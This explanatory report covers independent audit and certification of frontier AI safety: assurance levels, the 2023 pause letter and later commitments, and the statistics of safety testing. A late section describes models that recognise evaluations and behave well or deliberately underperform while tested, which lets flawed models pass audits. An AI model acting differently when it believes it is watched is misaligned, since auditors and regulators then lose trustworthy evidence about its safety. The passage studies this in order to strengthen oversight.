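# Independent audit and certification of advanced AI safety protocols

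## How audits, certificates and accreditation work

An independent audit is a structured check by an outside body of whether a company's claims, systems or practices meet stated criteria, ending in a conclusion that others can use. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, and shoppers rely on outside checks of food and electrical goods. The practice is much newer for advanced artificial intelligence. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to write shared safety protocols and have independent outside experts audit them. Companies, standards bodies and governments have since designed several similar arrangements. They took most of their terms from older industries but do not always use them in the original sense.

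### What there is to check

This report concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at one year behind the best existing performance on a broad set of capability tests, so a model can stop counting as frontier AI without changing.

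Many developers of advanced AI models have a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual procedure. Company staff first assess whether a new model crosses a capability threshold, for example whether it could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. If it does, they add safeguards, test whether the safeguards work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

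The tests themselves, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might ask it about laboratory procedures that experts regard as the hard part of making a weapon, score the answers, and compare the score with the threshold. Auditors check whether the company tested the right model and whether anyone acted on the score, since the evaluation does not establish either.

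### Who does the checking

The standard definitions come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). It classifies all checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked.

A first-party check is one that a company carries out on itself. It is still a first-party check if a consultant does the work on the company's behalf and under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest, such as a bank that examines a model before buying it. ISO/IEC also count consumer groups and regulators that enforce consumer-protection law as second parties. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the company and has no user's interest.

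AI companies use the term "third-party" more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum counts as "third-party assessment" some work in which outside specialists contribute expertise or labor to a developer's own assessment. Under the international definition, that work is a first-party check if the developer controls it.

Whether an auditor counts as a third party does not depend on who pays it. ISO/IEC distinguish independence, which is freedom from someone else's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An auditing firm that no developer owns or directs is independent, but people will reasonably doubt its impartiality if it depends on one developer's fees. Financial regulators combine the two concepts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US listed companies, and its *AS 1000* (2024) requires them to be independent both in fact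 and in appearance. An auditor fails that test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt the auditor's ability to judge impartially.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

These four words refer to different activities, and a company can truthfully claim one while readers think it means another. The table uses the international definitions, in which "testing" roughly corresponds to what AI researchers call model evaluation.

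| Term | Who does it | What it concerns | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone with a test procedure | Characteristics of a model | A measurement |
| Audit | Company staff or outsiders | Claims, systems or practices, against requirements fixed beforehand | A finding on how far they meet the requirements |
| Certification | A third party | A product, process, organisation or claim | A formal statement that it meets the requirements |
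| Accreditation | A recognised higher body | An auditor, tester or certifier | A formal statement that it is competent, impartial and consistent |

If a company issues the formal statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call that a declaration. Only a third party can certify.

An audit may end in a report listing problems rather than a certificate. A certificate covers only what is within its scope, so one for a company's customer-data security is no evidence about the company's tests for weapons knowledge. A certificate also carries no legal guarantee by itself. An accrediting body's authority can come from government, contracts or acceptance in the market, so accreditation means little unless the reader knows which body granted it.

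### One claim, step by step

Suppose that an invented AI company publishes this sentence: "We test every model for bioweapons assistance before release."

An auditor first has to work out what the claim covers. "Every model" might mean only the main public products, or it might also include versions built for single customers, previews for business partners, and models that only employees use. "Release" could mean the public launch or the first day any outsider had access. The claim also doesn't cover results, so a company could test a model, find that it gave dangerous help, release it anyway and still have told the truth. At this stage the auditor needs the company's written definitions and a person with the authority to confirm them.

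ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about past events is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. An auditor would verify a developer's claim to have tested a system, but validate its claim that the system is safe to release. Validation is much harder, and the developer would normally support the safety claim with a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

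The auditor next writes the criterion, before starting to gather evidence. For example, it might require that, for each model anyone outside the company can use, staff ran all the biological tests in the safety framework on the released version with its safeguards switched off, and that a named executive signed the results before the first outside access. To write the criterion, the auditor must see the safety framework, the test specifications and any law or standard that applies.

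The choice of criterion can decide the outcome. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for checking company statements about matters other than past financial results, gives customer satisfaction as an example. One assessor might count resolved complaints and another might count repeat purchases, and they can reach different verdicts on the same business. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of criteria. The obvious alternative is to assess a company against its own policy, but the company can write that policy so that it is easy to meet.

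The auditor then gathers evidence, which requires access to records and staff. To check the word "every", the auditor needs a complete list of models, and a list from the press office is not enough. The auditor can use computing records and deployment logs to find models that nobody mentioned. For each model, or for a sample, the auditor needs the dated test logs, the questions and scoring rules, and evidence that the version tested was the version released. Interviews may reveal whether anyone skipped a test to meet a launch date.

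The auditor can also repeat some of the tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. The auditor's results are unlikely to match the company's exactly, since small changes of wording can shift a model's answers and the same question can produce different answers on different runs. The tests may also measure the wrong thing. High scores on questions about pathogens, for example, may reflect knowledge of general microbiology rather than an ability to help build a weapon. If the criterion requires only that the company ran tests, the company can meet it with worthless ones.

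The auditor then has to judge whether any lapse is material, meaning large enough to matter to the people relying on the claim. Suppose the records show that the company tested nineteen of its twenty models on time and the twentieth, a minor update, two days after launch. The claim is literally false, but the auditor has to see the company's explanation and its record of who approved the launch before deciding whether the lapse is material. The PCAOB tells financial auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and not to settle for less than persuasive evidence. Quantity can't make up for poor quality, so a thousand pages of test output from the wrong version of the model would be useless.

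The audit report sets out the scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the conclusion and the reasons for it, and recommended repairs. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in a draft, under controls that prevent it from influencing the conclusion. They would send the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. In the invented case, the auditor might report that the claim held for nineteen of twenty public models and that models for internal use were out of scope. If the company had refused to provide its logs, an auditor following the IAASB rules would have to qualify the conclusion or, if that was not enough, decline to give one or resign.

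The last step is follow-up. A claim about "every model" includes future models, so the audit's finding can become outdated with the next release. The auditor needs notice of new models and proof that the company made the repairs. ISO/IEC call these repeated checks surveillance, and a certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificate if it finds that the requirements are no longer met. Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing that findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions fail, because changes to an AI system can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They concede that there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new check.

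### Limited and reasonable assurance

Audits vary greatly in depth, and accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, under the IAASB rules, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error.

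*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), gives sample conclusions that show the difference. In the stronger form, reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that "in our opinion" the company's assertion is reasonable. In the weaker form, limited assurance, the practitioner states only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the assertion is materially wrong. The value of the weaker conclusion depends entirely on how hard the practitioner looked, though a hurried reader could mistake it for full approval.

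For limited assurance on the bioweapons claim, an auditor might interview the safety team, read the policy and inspect the logs for two or three models. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably also want to build the list of models independently, test whether the company's release controls stop an untested model, and repeat a sample of the evaluations. The IAASB holds that criteria unsuitable for one level are unsuitable for the other, so a criterion too vague for reasonable assurance is also too vague for limited assurance.

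Limited assurance also covers a wide range. At a minimum, it must raise users' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount, and at most it falls just short of reasonable assurance. ICAEW gives the example of a review of a listed company's half-year accounts. Light work is defensible there because the same auditor has recently done a full annual audit and the figures come from double-entry bookkeeping. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee may have worked out on a spreadsheet. A developer's safety claim looks more like the carbon footprint, because the methods are new, the criteria may be the developer's own, and the auditor has few past results for comparison. Limited assurance on an AI report therefore probably deserves less trust than limited assurance on a set of accounts.

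Neither level of assurance amounts to certainty. The PCAOB describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute. The IAASB's reasons are that auditors test selectively, a company's internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. An auditor can reach a wrong conclusion when a company's statement is mistaken, the company's controls miss the mistake, and the auditor's procedures miss it too. Auditors directly influence only the last of these. They do not ordinarily put a number on the result, so "reasonable assurance" does not mean a 95 per cent probability or any other figure.

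The public tends to expect more from an audit than it provides, for instance that it will rule out fraud. Auditors call this difference the expectations gap. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for frontier AI, and only the upper two are meant to offer serious protection against deliberate deception. AI audits can also be misunderstood in another way, because an auditor can have strong evidence that a company ran its tests but little evidence about whether the model is safe.

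### Six questions about any audit

Two arrangements can both be called independent audits and deserve very different amounts of trust. Answering six questions reveals most of the difference.

- Who picks the auditor? It can be the company's management, but also a legislature or the people who will rely on the report. A company with a free choice can shop around for a lenient auditor.
- Who pays? Even when the fee does not depend on the findings, an auditor may worry that next year's contract does. Under the arrangement known as "auditee pays", the audited company both chooses the auditor and pays the bill.
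- Against what standard? The yardstick may be a law, a published technical standard or the company's own policy, which the company can rewrite.
- With what access? Some assessors can only send questions to a model and read the answers. Others have non-public access, meaning access to such things as model internals, training records, internal documents and staff.
- Who sees the result? A report may stop at the company's board or go on to regulators, customers or the public, and somebody has to decide what to black out on the way.
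- Who can act on it? A certifier can withdraw its own certificate. Blocking a release takes someone with legal power over the company, and customers can act only by refusing to buy.

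## The 2023 open letter that asked for outside audits

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, brought the idea of outside audits for frontier AI to a wide public. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works on extreme risks from new technologies. Its staff wrote the letter, dated 22 March 2023, after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other organisations. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk.

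The signatures are only rough evidence of support for audits. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) concedes that most signatories did not help draft the letter and that some disagreed with parts of it.

### What the letter asked for

The letter's main request was that all laboratories pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause.

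The request for audits is two sentences long. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write and adopt "a set of shared safety protocols", which independent outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were to ensure that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

It is unclear from the letter what the auditors would audit. On a literal reading, they would audit the protocols, which means judging whether the rules are good enough. But good rules are no use if a laboratory ignores them, so someone would also have to check whether each company follows them. These tasks need different skills. Judging the rules means deciding, for example, whether a set of biological tests would catch a dangerous model. Checking that companies follow them is closer to ordinary auditing and involves examining test logs and release dates.

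Under the letter's proposal, independent experts would also help write the protocols, and the same people could then audit them. An expert who helped write a protocol has a reason to find it adequate, so a careful version of the scheme would use different experts for the audits.

The letter does not name an auditor or overseer or give either any powers. A separate list of tasks for policymakers includes "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" and new regulators for AI, but the institute did not connect these to the protocols.

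The institute was clearer about timing. It quoted OpenAI's statement that it might at some point be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems, and added, "That point is now." Review before training is demanding because there is no finished model to test, so an auditor could examine only plans, earlier models and forecasts.

The letter also contains a milder test, under which developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks "manageable", with more confidence needed where the potential effects are larger. This test allows some risk and sets no single standard of proof. The institute did not explain how the two tests fit together.

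### The footnote about the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, appears only in the letter's fourth footnote. There, the institute cited the OECD's AI Principles as legal precedent for the phrase "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", because they require that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". The institute did not propose the OECD as an auditor.

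The OECD wording is a weaker test than the letter's. It allows a system to pose a reasonable risk, and it does not specify how sure anyone must be. The letter's phrase comes from criminal trials, where it describes how sure a jury must be to convict.

Suppose three of four assessors conclude, on little evidence, that a new model could not help a novice build a weapon. The fourth gives good reasons to think it might. A regulator applying the OECD wording could accept the majority's view and approve the model. Under the letter's standard, the model fails because the fourth assessor has raised a reasonable doubt.

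A charitable reader could combine the two tests, taking the footnote to define "safe" as free of unreasonable risk and the main text to set how certain people must be of it. That makes the demand easier to meet, since hardly any useful technology is free of all risk. But the OECD Principles are then a precedent only for the definition of "safe", which is the easier half of the phrase. They are also a poor example of legal precedent, since they are not binding law.

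### The follow-up brief

Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief with seven recommendations for governments. The first is mandatory third-party auditing and certification.

The audit requirement would apply to any model that is general-purpose, trained with large amounts of computing power, or intended for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. A model would need to meet only one of these criteria, so the scope is very wide and includes small general-purpose chatbots and credit-scoring programs. The institute gave no figure for how much computing power counts as large.

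Accredited auditors would test each system on a range of benchmarks, checking, for example, whether it could serve as a weapon and whether it behaved unethically. To test for unethical behavior, the brief cites MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures traits including power-seeking and ethical violations. A developer would need a certificate to deploy its system. To get one, it would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks, disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable," and have procedures for limiting the harm from them.

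The institute modelled this on the conformity assessments in the European Union's draft AI Act. The draft required them for high-risk systems before deployment and again after any substantial modification, and in some cases an independent third party had to carry them out. The institute contrasted the draft with the United States' general framework for AI risk, which was voluntary and let organisations "accept" the risks they created for society.

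The brief's scheme is more workable than the letter's, partly because its test is easier to pass. An auditor can check whether a developer took precautions and disclosed the risks that remained. However, the brief does not specify whether the developer, the auditor or the government decides which risks are tolerable. If the developer decides, the scheme has much the same flaw that the institute found in the American framework.

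The brief's recommendation on audits does not contain the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt", but other parts of the brief keep that standard. The institute described the pause as lasting until laboratories have protocols to ensure that their systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. It also wanted professionals with a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, such as some financial advisers, to prove to the same standard that an AI system would be as loyal and careful as a human before relying on it.

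Other recommendations would give governments more control. Developers would need a comprehensive risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialised computing power, which in practice means before training. New national agencies would have the power to audit AI's effects on people's rights and wellbeing and act on the risks they found.

### Objections and replies

Some critics liked the idea of a pause but declined to sign the letter because they knew of no audit or protocol that could prove a future AI system safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If companies later adopted weak protocols and declared the standard met, signatories would find it hard to object that no existing protocol could meet it.

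One reply is that the letter asked for "at least" six months, so the pause could continue until someone found a method. The Future of Life Institute accepted that the necessary coordination would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". But *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay on an online forum, objects that a temporary moratorium would probably be extended by default, because there is no apparent way to "prove" a new system safe. Both sides accept that the method was missing, but they disagree about whether developers should have to wait for it.

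The institute cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by combining DNA from different sources. Researchers had halted experiments because of possible hazards. At the conference, scientists and government experts prohibited some experiments and wrote safety rules for others. The conference is a good precedent for stopping work to write shared rules, but a weaker one for the letter's standard of proof, since the institute did not claim that the Asilomar rules had met such a strict standard.

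Other critics worried that rivals abroad would catch up. The institute answered that the pause affected only the largest training runs and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This answer conflicts with the one about duration. If adequate protocols take years to develop and the pause lasts until they exist, rivals who do not join it have years to catch up. The letter asked for a pause that included "all key actors", which would solve the problem if every country enforced it.

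Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". The institute replied that work on present and future harms is compatible. The disagreement affects what an auditor looks for, because a system could pass every test for weapons knowledge and still discriminate against job applicants.

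Industry raised a more practical objection to the proposal for mandatory audits. BSA (2024), a software trade association, argued that such audits might not yet be workable because there were no comprehensive standards for AI systems or for auditing them, no robust rules for auditors' professional conduct, and too few resources. BSA has an interest in the matter because its industry would have to undergo the audits. Still, Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, found the same lack of criteria in 2026.

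The institute had wanted a pause partly to give governments time to fill such gaps. Without a pause, a law requiring certificates from accredited auditors could block nearly every deployment for lack of auditors. Governments might instead accredit auditors who are not ready, which would make the certificates nearly worthless.

### What became of the request

The laboratories did not pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, concluded in *The Pause Letter* that if anything they had sped up. He repeated the demand for shared protocols audited by independent experts, but dropped the words "beyond a reasonable doubt". He had also given up on persuading the companies, and wrote that lawmakers would have to impose safety "from the outside".

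Companies wrote their own safety protocols instead of shared ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks by 21 May 2024. That day, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the nearest thing so far to the shared protocols that the letter requested. The companies included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China.

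In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the company chose them and what it would do if a model reached them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

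The companies therefore shared a template, but their thresholds could differ, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models without either breaking its promises.

Outside checking was optional. Companies were to consider the results of independent evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders helped to assess their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks, and their adherence to those frameworks. This wording usefully separates whether a framework is adequate from whether the company follows it, a distinction the letter did not make. But a company could satisfy the clause by stating that no outsider had checked either one.

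The table applies the previous section's six questions to the letter, the brief and the Seoul commitments.

| Question | Open letter, March 2023 | Policy brief, April 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Not stated | Not stated, but the auditor needs accreditation | The company, if it wants one |
| Who pays? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Against what standard? | Shared protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | Appropriate precautions and disclosure of tolerable risks | The company's own framework and thresholds |
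| With what access? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who sees the result? | Not stated | Not stated, apart from disclosure of remaining risks | The public, except for sensitive details, some of which may go to governments |
| Who can act on it? | Not stated | The auditor, by refusing a certificate, and a national agency | The company |

Reactions to the commitments were mixed. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release that announced them, Bengio called them an important step but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on an online forum, is more sceptical. It notes that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them, so a company could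 publish a meaningless framework without anyone noticing. Independent audits are one remedy, but the commitments did not require them.

The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build such AI safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not mention audits. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025.

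This replaces the auditor's verdict with the judgment of scientists in general, so a developer would find it harder to shop around for a lenient verdict. However, nobody is responsible for declaring a consensus, and the statement does not define "broad". Consensus about a whole technology also cannot show whether a particular company's system is safe, so someone would still have to check individual systems after the prohibition ended.

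The statement makes public buy-in a separate condition for lifting the prohibition, so the prohibition could continue even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of respondents held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

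The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a July 2026 letter in which AI company employees and some chief executives asked the US government for a way to slow AI development. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". According to the letter, however, no company or country would slow down unilaterally. The institute had made a similar point in 2023, suggesting that laboratories might welcome a pause but feel unable to stop while their competitors continued.

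## What testing can show about safety beyond a reasonable doubt

The 2023 open letter borrowed its standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, from criminal law. American criminal courts had long applied this standard when the US Supreme Court held explicitly, in *In re Winship* (1970), that the Constitution requires it. A New York judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge conceded that the evidence might not prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, but state law required only that guilt be more likely than not. The boy faced up to six years in a training school. The Supreme Court reversed the finding.

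Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that every trial has a margin of error. When one side could lose something as valuable as liberty, the law reduces the risk to that side by placing the burden of proof on the other. Justice John Harlan, who agreed with the result, added that the choice of a standard of proof reflects how bad society considers each possible mistake compared with the other.

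Under the letter's standard, the developer has to prove that the system is safe, so a reasonable doubt counts against release. If AI regulators copied the criminal courts exactly, they would instead treat the system as the accused and leave it on the market until someone proved it dangerous. Akash (2023), in *Reframing the burden of proof*, also called for shifting the burden to the developer. Harlan's reasoning supports this shift if wrongly releasing a system is much worse than wrongly holding it back. That is plausible for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, but less so for a program that drafts emails. Holding back a safe system also deprives people of whatever good it would have done.

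The letter's standard would also require a safety auditor to judge how a system will behave in billions of future uses, whereas a jury decides whether one past event happened.

### The probability that judges and jurors have in mind

Researchers have repeatedly asked judges to put a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt". In an early survey, described by Simon and Mahan in *Quantifying burdens of proof* (1971), judges translated the phrase into "a statement of probability", and their answers averaged 8.9 out of 10. In 1982 McCauliff reported an average of 90.3 per cent among 195 federal judges. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) found an average of 90.1 per cent among 124 judges, nearly all from state courts.

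The averages don't show some of the disagreement. About a third of Simon and Mahan's judges answered 100 per cent, and another third answered 80 per cent. Their 69 jurors averaged only 7.9 out of 10. The NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research (2008) surveyed more than 1,200 people who had served on criminal juries in New South Wales, Australia. Of these, 55 per cent thought "beyond reasonable doubt" meant being sure of guilt, 23 per cent "almost sure" and 12 per cent "very likely".

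Many lawyers think it is misguided to put a number on reasonable doubt. One appeal judge called it "a search for fool's gold", and under the standard jury instruction in Washington, DC, the government need not prove guilt to a mathematical certainty. But an auditor can't avoid numbers as easily, because test results are rates.

If "beyond a reasonable doubt" means about 90 per cent sure, a regulator who applies that standard to the claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe is accepting about a one-in-ten chance that it will. Nobody would board an airliner with those odds of crashing. The phrase gives, at best, a level of confidence, so a useful safety claim also needs a maximum failure rate.

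### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of failing dangerously on each task. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

An auditor who has seen *n* clean results wants to know how large *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies:

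(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows what it implies for a developer whose models handle a billion tasks a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures a day at that rate |
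|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Three million perfect results are thus compatible with a thousand dangerous failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same one-in-a-million bound. AI developers often leave out this kind of calculation, and *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) criticizes model evaluations for frequently failing to account for statistical uncertainty at all.

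Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Their traditional target for the most critical systems is about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To support that target by testing alone, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that engineers can't establish such high reliability before deployment by observing a system's operation alone.

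A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. An auditor who starts with no idea of the failure rate might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean trials, that auditor should put the chance of another *n* clean trials at (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is about one half. Even after a million clean trials, there would be about an even chance of at least one failure in the next million. Most auditors would start with more favourable assumptions, but part of their confidence would then come from those assumptions and not from the tests.

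AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, since they can run many copies of a model cheaply. At a billion tasks a day, three million tasks take about four minutes. Butler and Finelli accepted that fast testing could make very low failure rates measurable for some slow systems, but noted that someone also has to check that each output is right. If an expert needed ten minutes per answer, checking three million answers would take about 250 working years. Developers can use other AI models as graders, but then the auditor has to know how often the graders miss a dangerous answer.

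The formula also assumes that the test tasks resemble real use, which is a poor assumption when people are trying to make the system fail. An attacker who finds one prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can use it thousands of times, however rare it was in a random sample.

Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs, and projected the trend forward. For five of the six, testers would have needed more than 100,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove. Strictly speaking, a repaired program is also a new program with no failure-free trials of its own, and the same is true of an updated AI model.

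Developers can also combine safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding a separate filter that checks its answers. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that failures are unrelated. They cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. A request worded to fool a model could well fool a filter built from a similar model.

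### What a clean audit does to the odds

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a regulator also wants to know how likely it is that a model that passed its audit is dangerous. That depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the audit and how well the audit distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

Suppose an audit tests 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous flaw. It catches 90 per cent of the flawed models and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the sound ones, so it passes 10 flawed models and 855 sound ones. The audit does a lot of good by cutting the share of flawed models from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent among those that pass, but 10 dangerous models are still approved. It also fails 45 sound models along with the 90 flawed ones, so a third of the failures are false alarms.

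If some flawed models recognise the audit and behave well while it lasts, so that it catches only 45 per cent of them, it passes 55 flawed models. Their share of the models that pass rises to about 6 per cent, but the certificates look the same as before.

| Chance of a flaw before the audit | After a clean audit that catches 90% | After a clean audit that catches 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
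| 10% | 1.2% | 6% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 37% |

Two people can accept the same audit and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they started from different rows of the table. No auditor has a record of past frontier models that would show which row is right.

Repeating the audit helps only if the second audit can catch what the first one missed. If the two audits' errors are unrelated, a second clean result would cut the chance of a remaining flaw from 1.2 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. If a model hides its flaw in the same way both times, the second result adds almost nothing.

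### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The model might behave better than usual or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, but it might also misbehave because it infers that nothing real is at stake.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. They collected 746 records of AI sessions of both kinds and asked each model which were which. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed-source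 families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest, so their successors will probably score even higher.

Because Li and colleagues asked models directly about testing, they regard these scores as an upper limit on what models do unprompted. But models do sometimes raise the subject themselves. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

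*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) gives reason to doubt that an auditor can tell whether a model has noticed a test just by reading what it writes. The researchers examined the internal activity of six openly available models and found a signal in each that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. They then gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had another AI model check the answers for any mention of being tested. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained none, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. The signal may partly reflect differences in subject or style between test questions and everyday chat, so it doesn't prove that the models knew they were being tested. But an auditor can't treat the lack of any mention of a test as evidence that a model failed to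 notice it.

Neither study measured how often an audit misses a dangerous flaw because the model recognizes that it is being tested, so the halving in the example above is an assumption. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

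Researchers can also strengthen or suppress the internal signal and see whether the model's behavior changes. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which doing this changed safety-relevant behavior. Outside auditors need non-public access to do this to a closed model.

### When the safety argument is wrong

The calculations so far have assumed that the auditor's reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning used to estimate it can matter more than the risk itself.

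Suppose a developer calculates that a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. There is a 1 per cent chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then:

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0001

The total risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the advertised one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument behind the advertised figure is flawed. If the developer lowered the calculated risk to one in a billion, the total would barely change.

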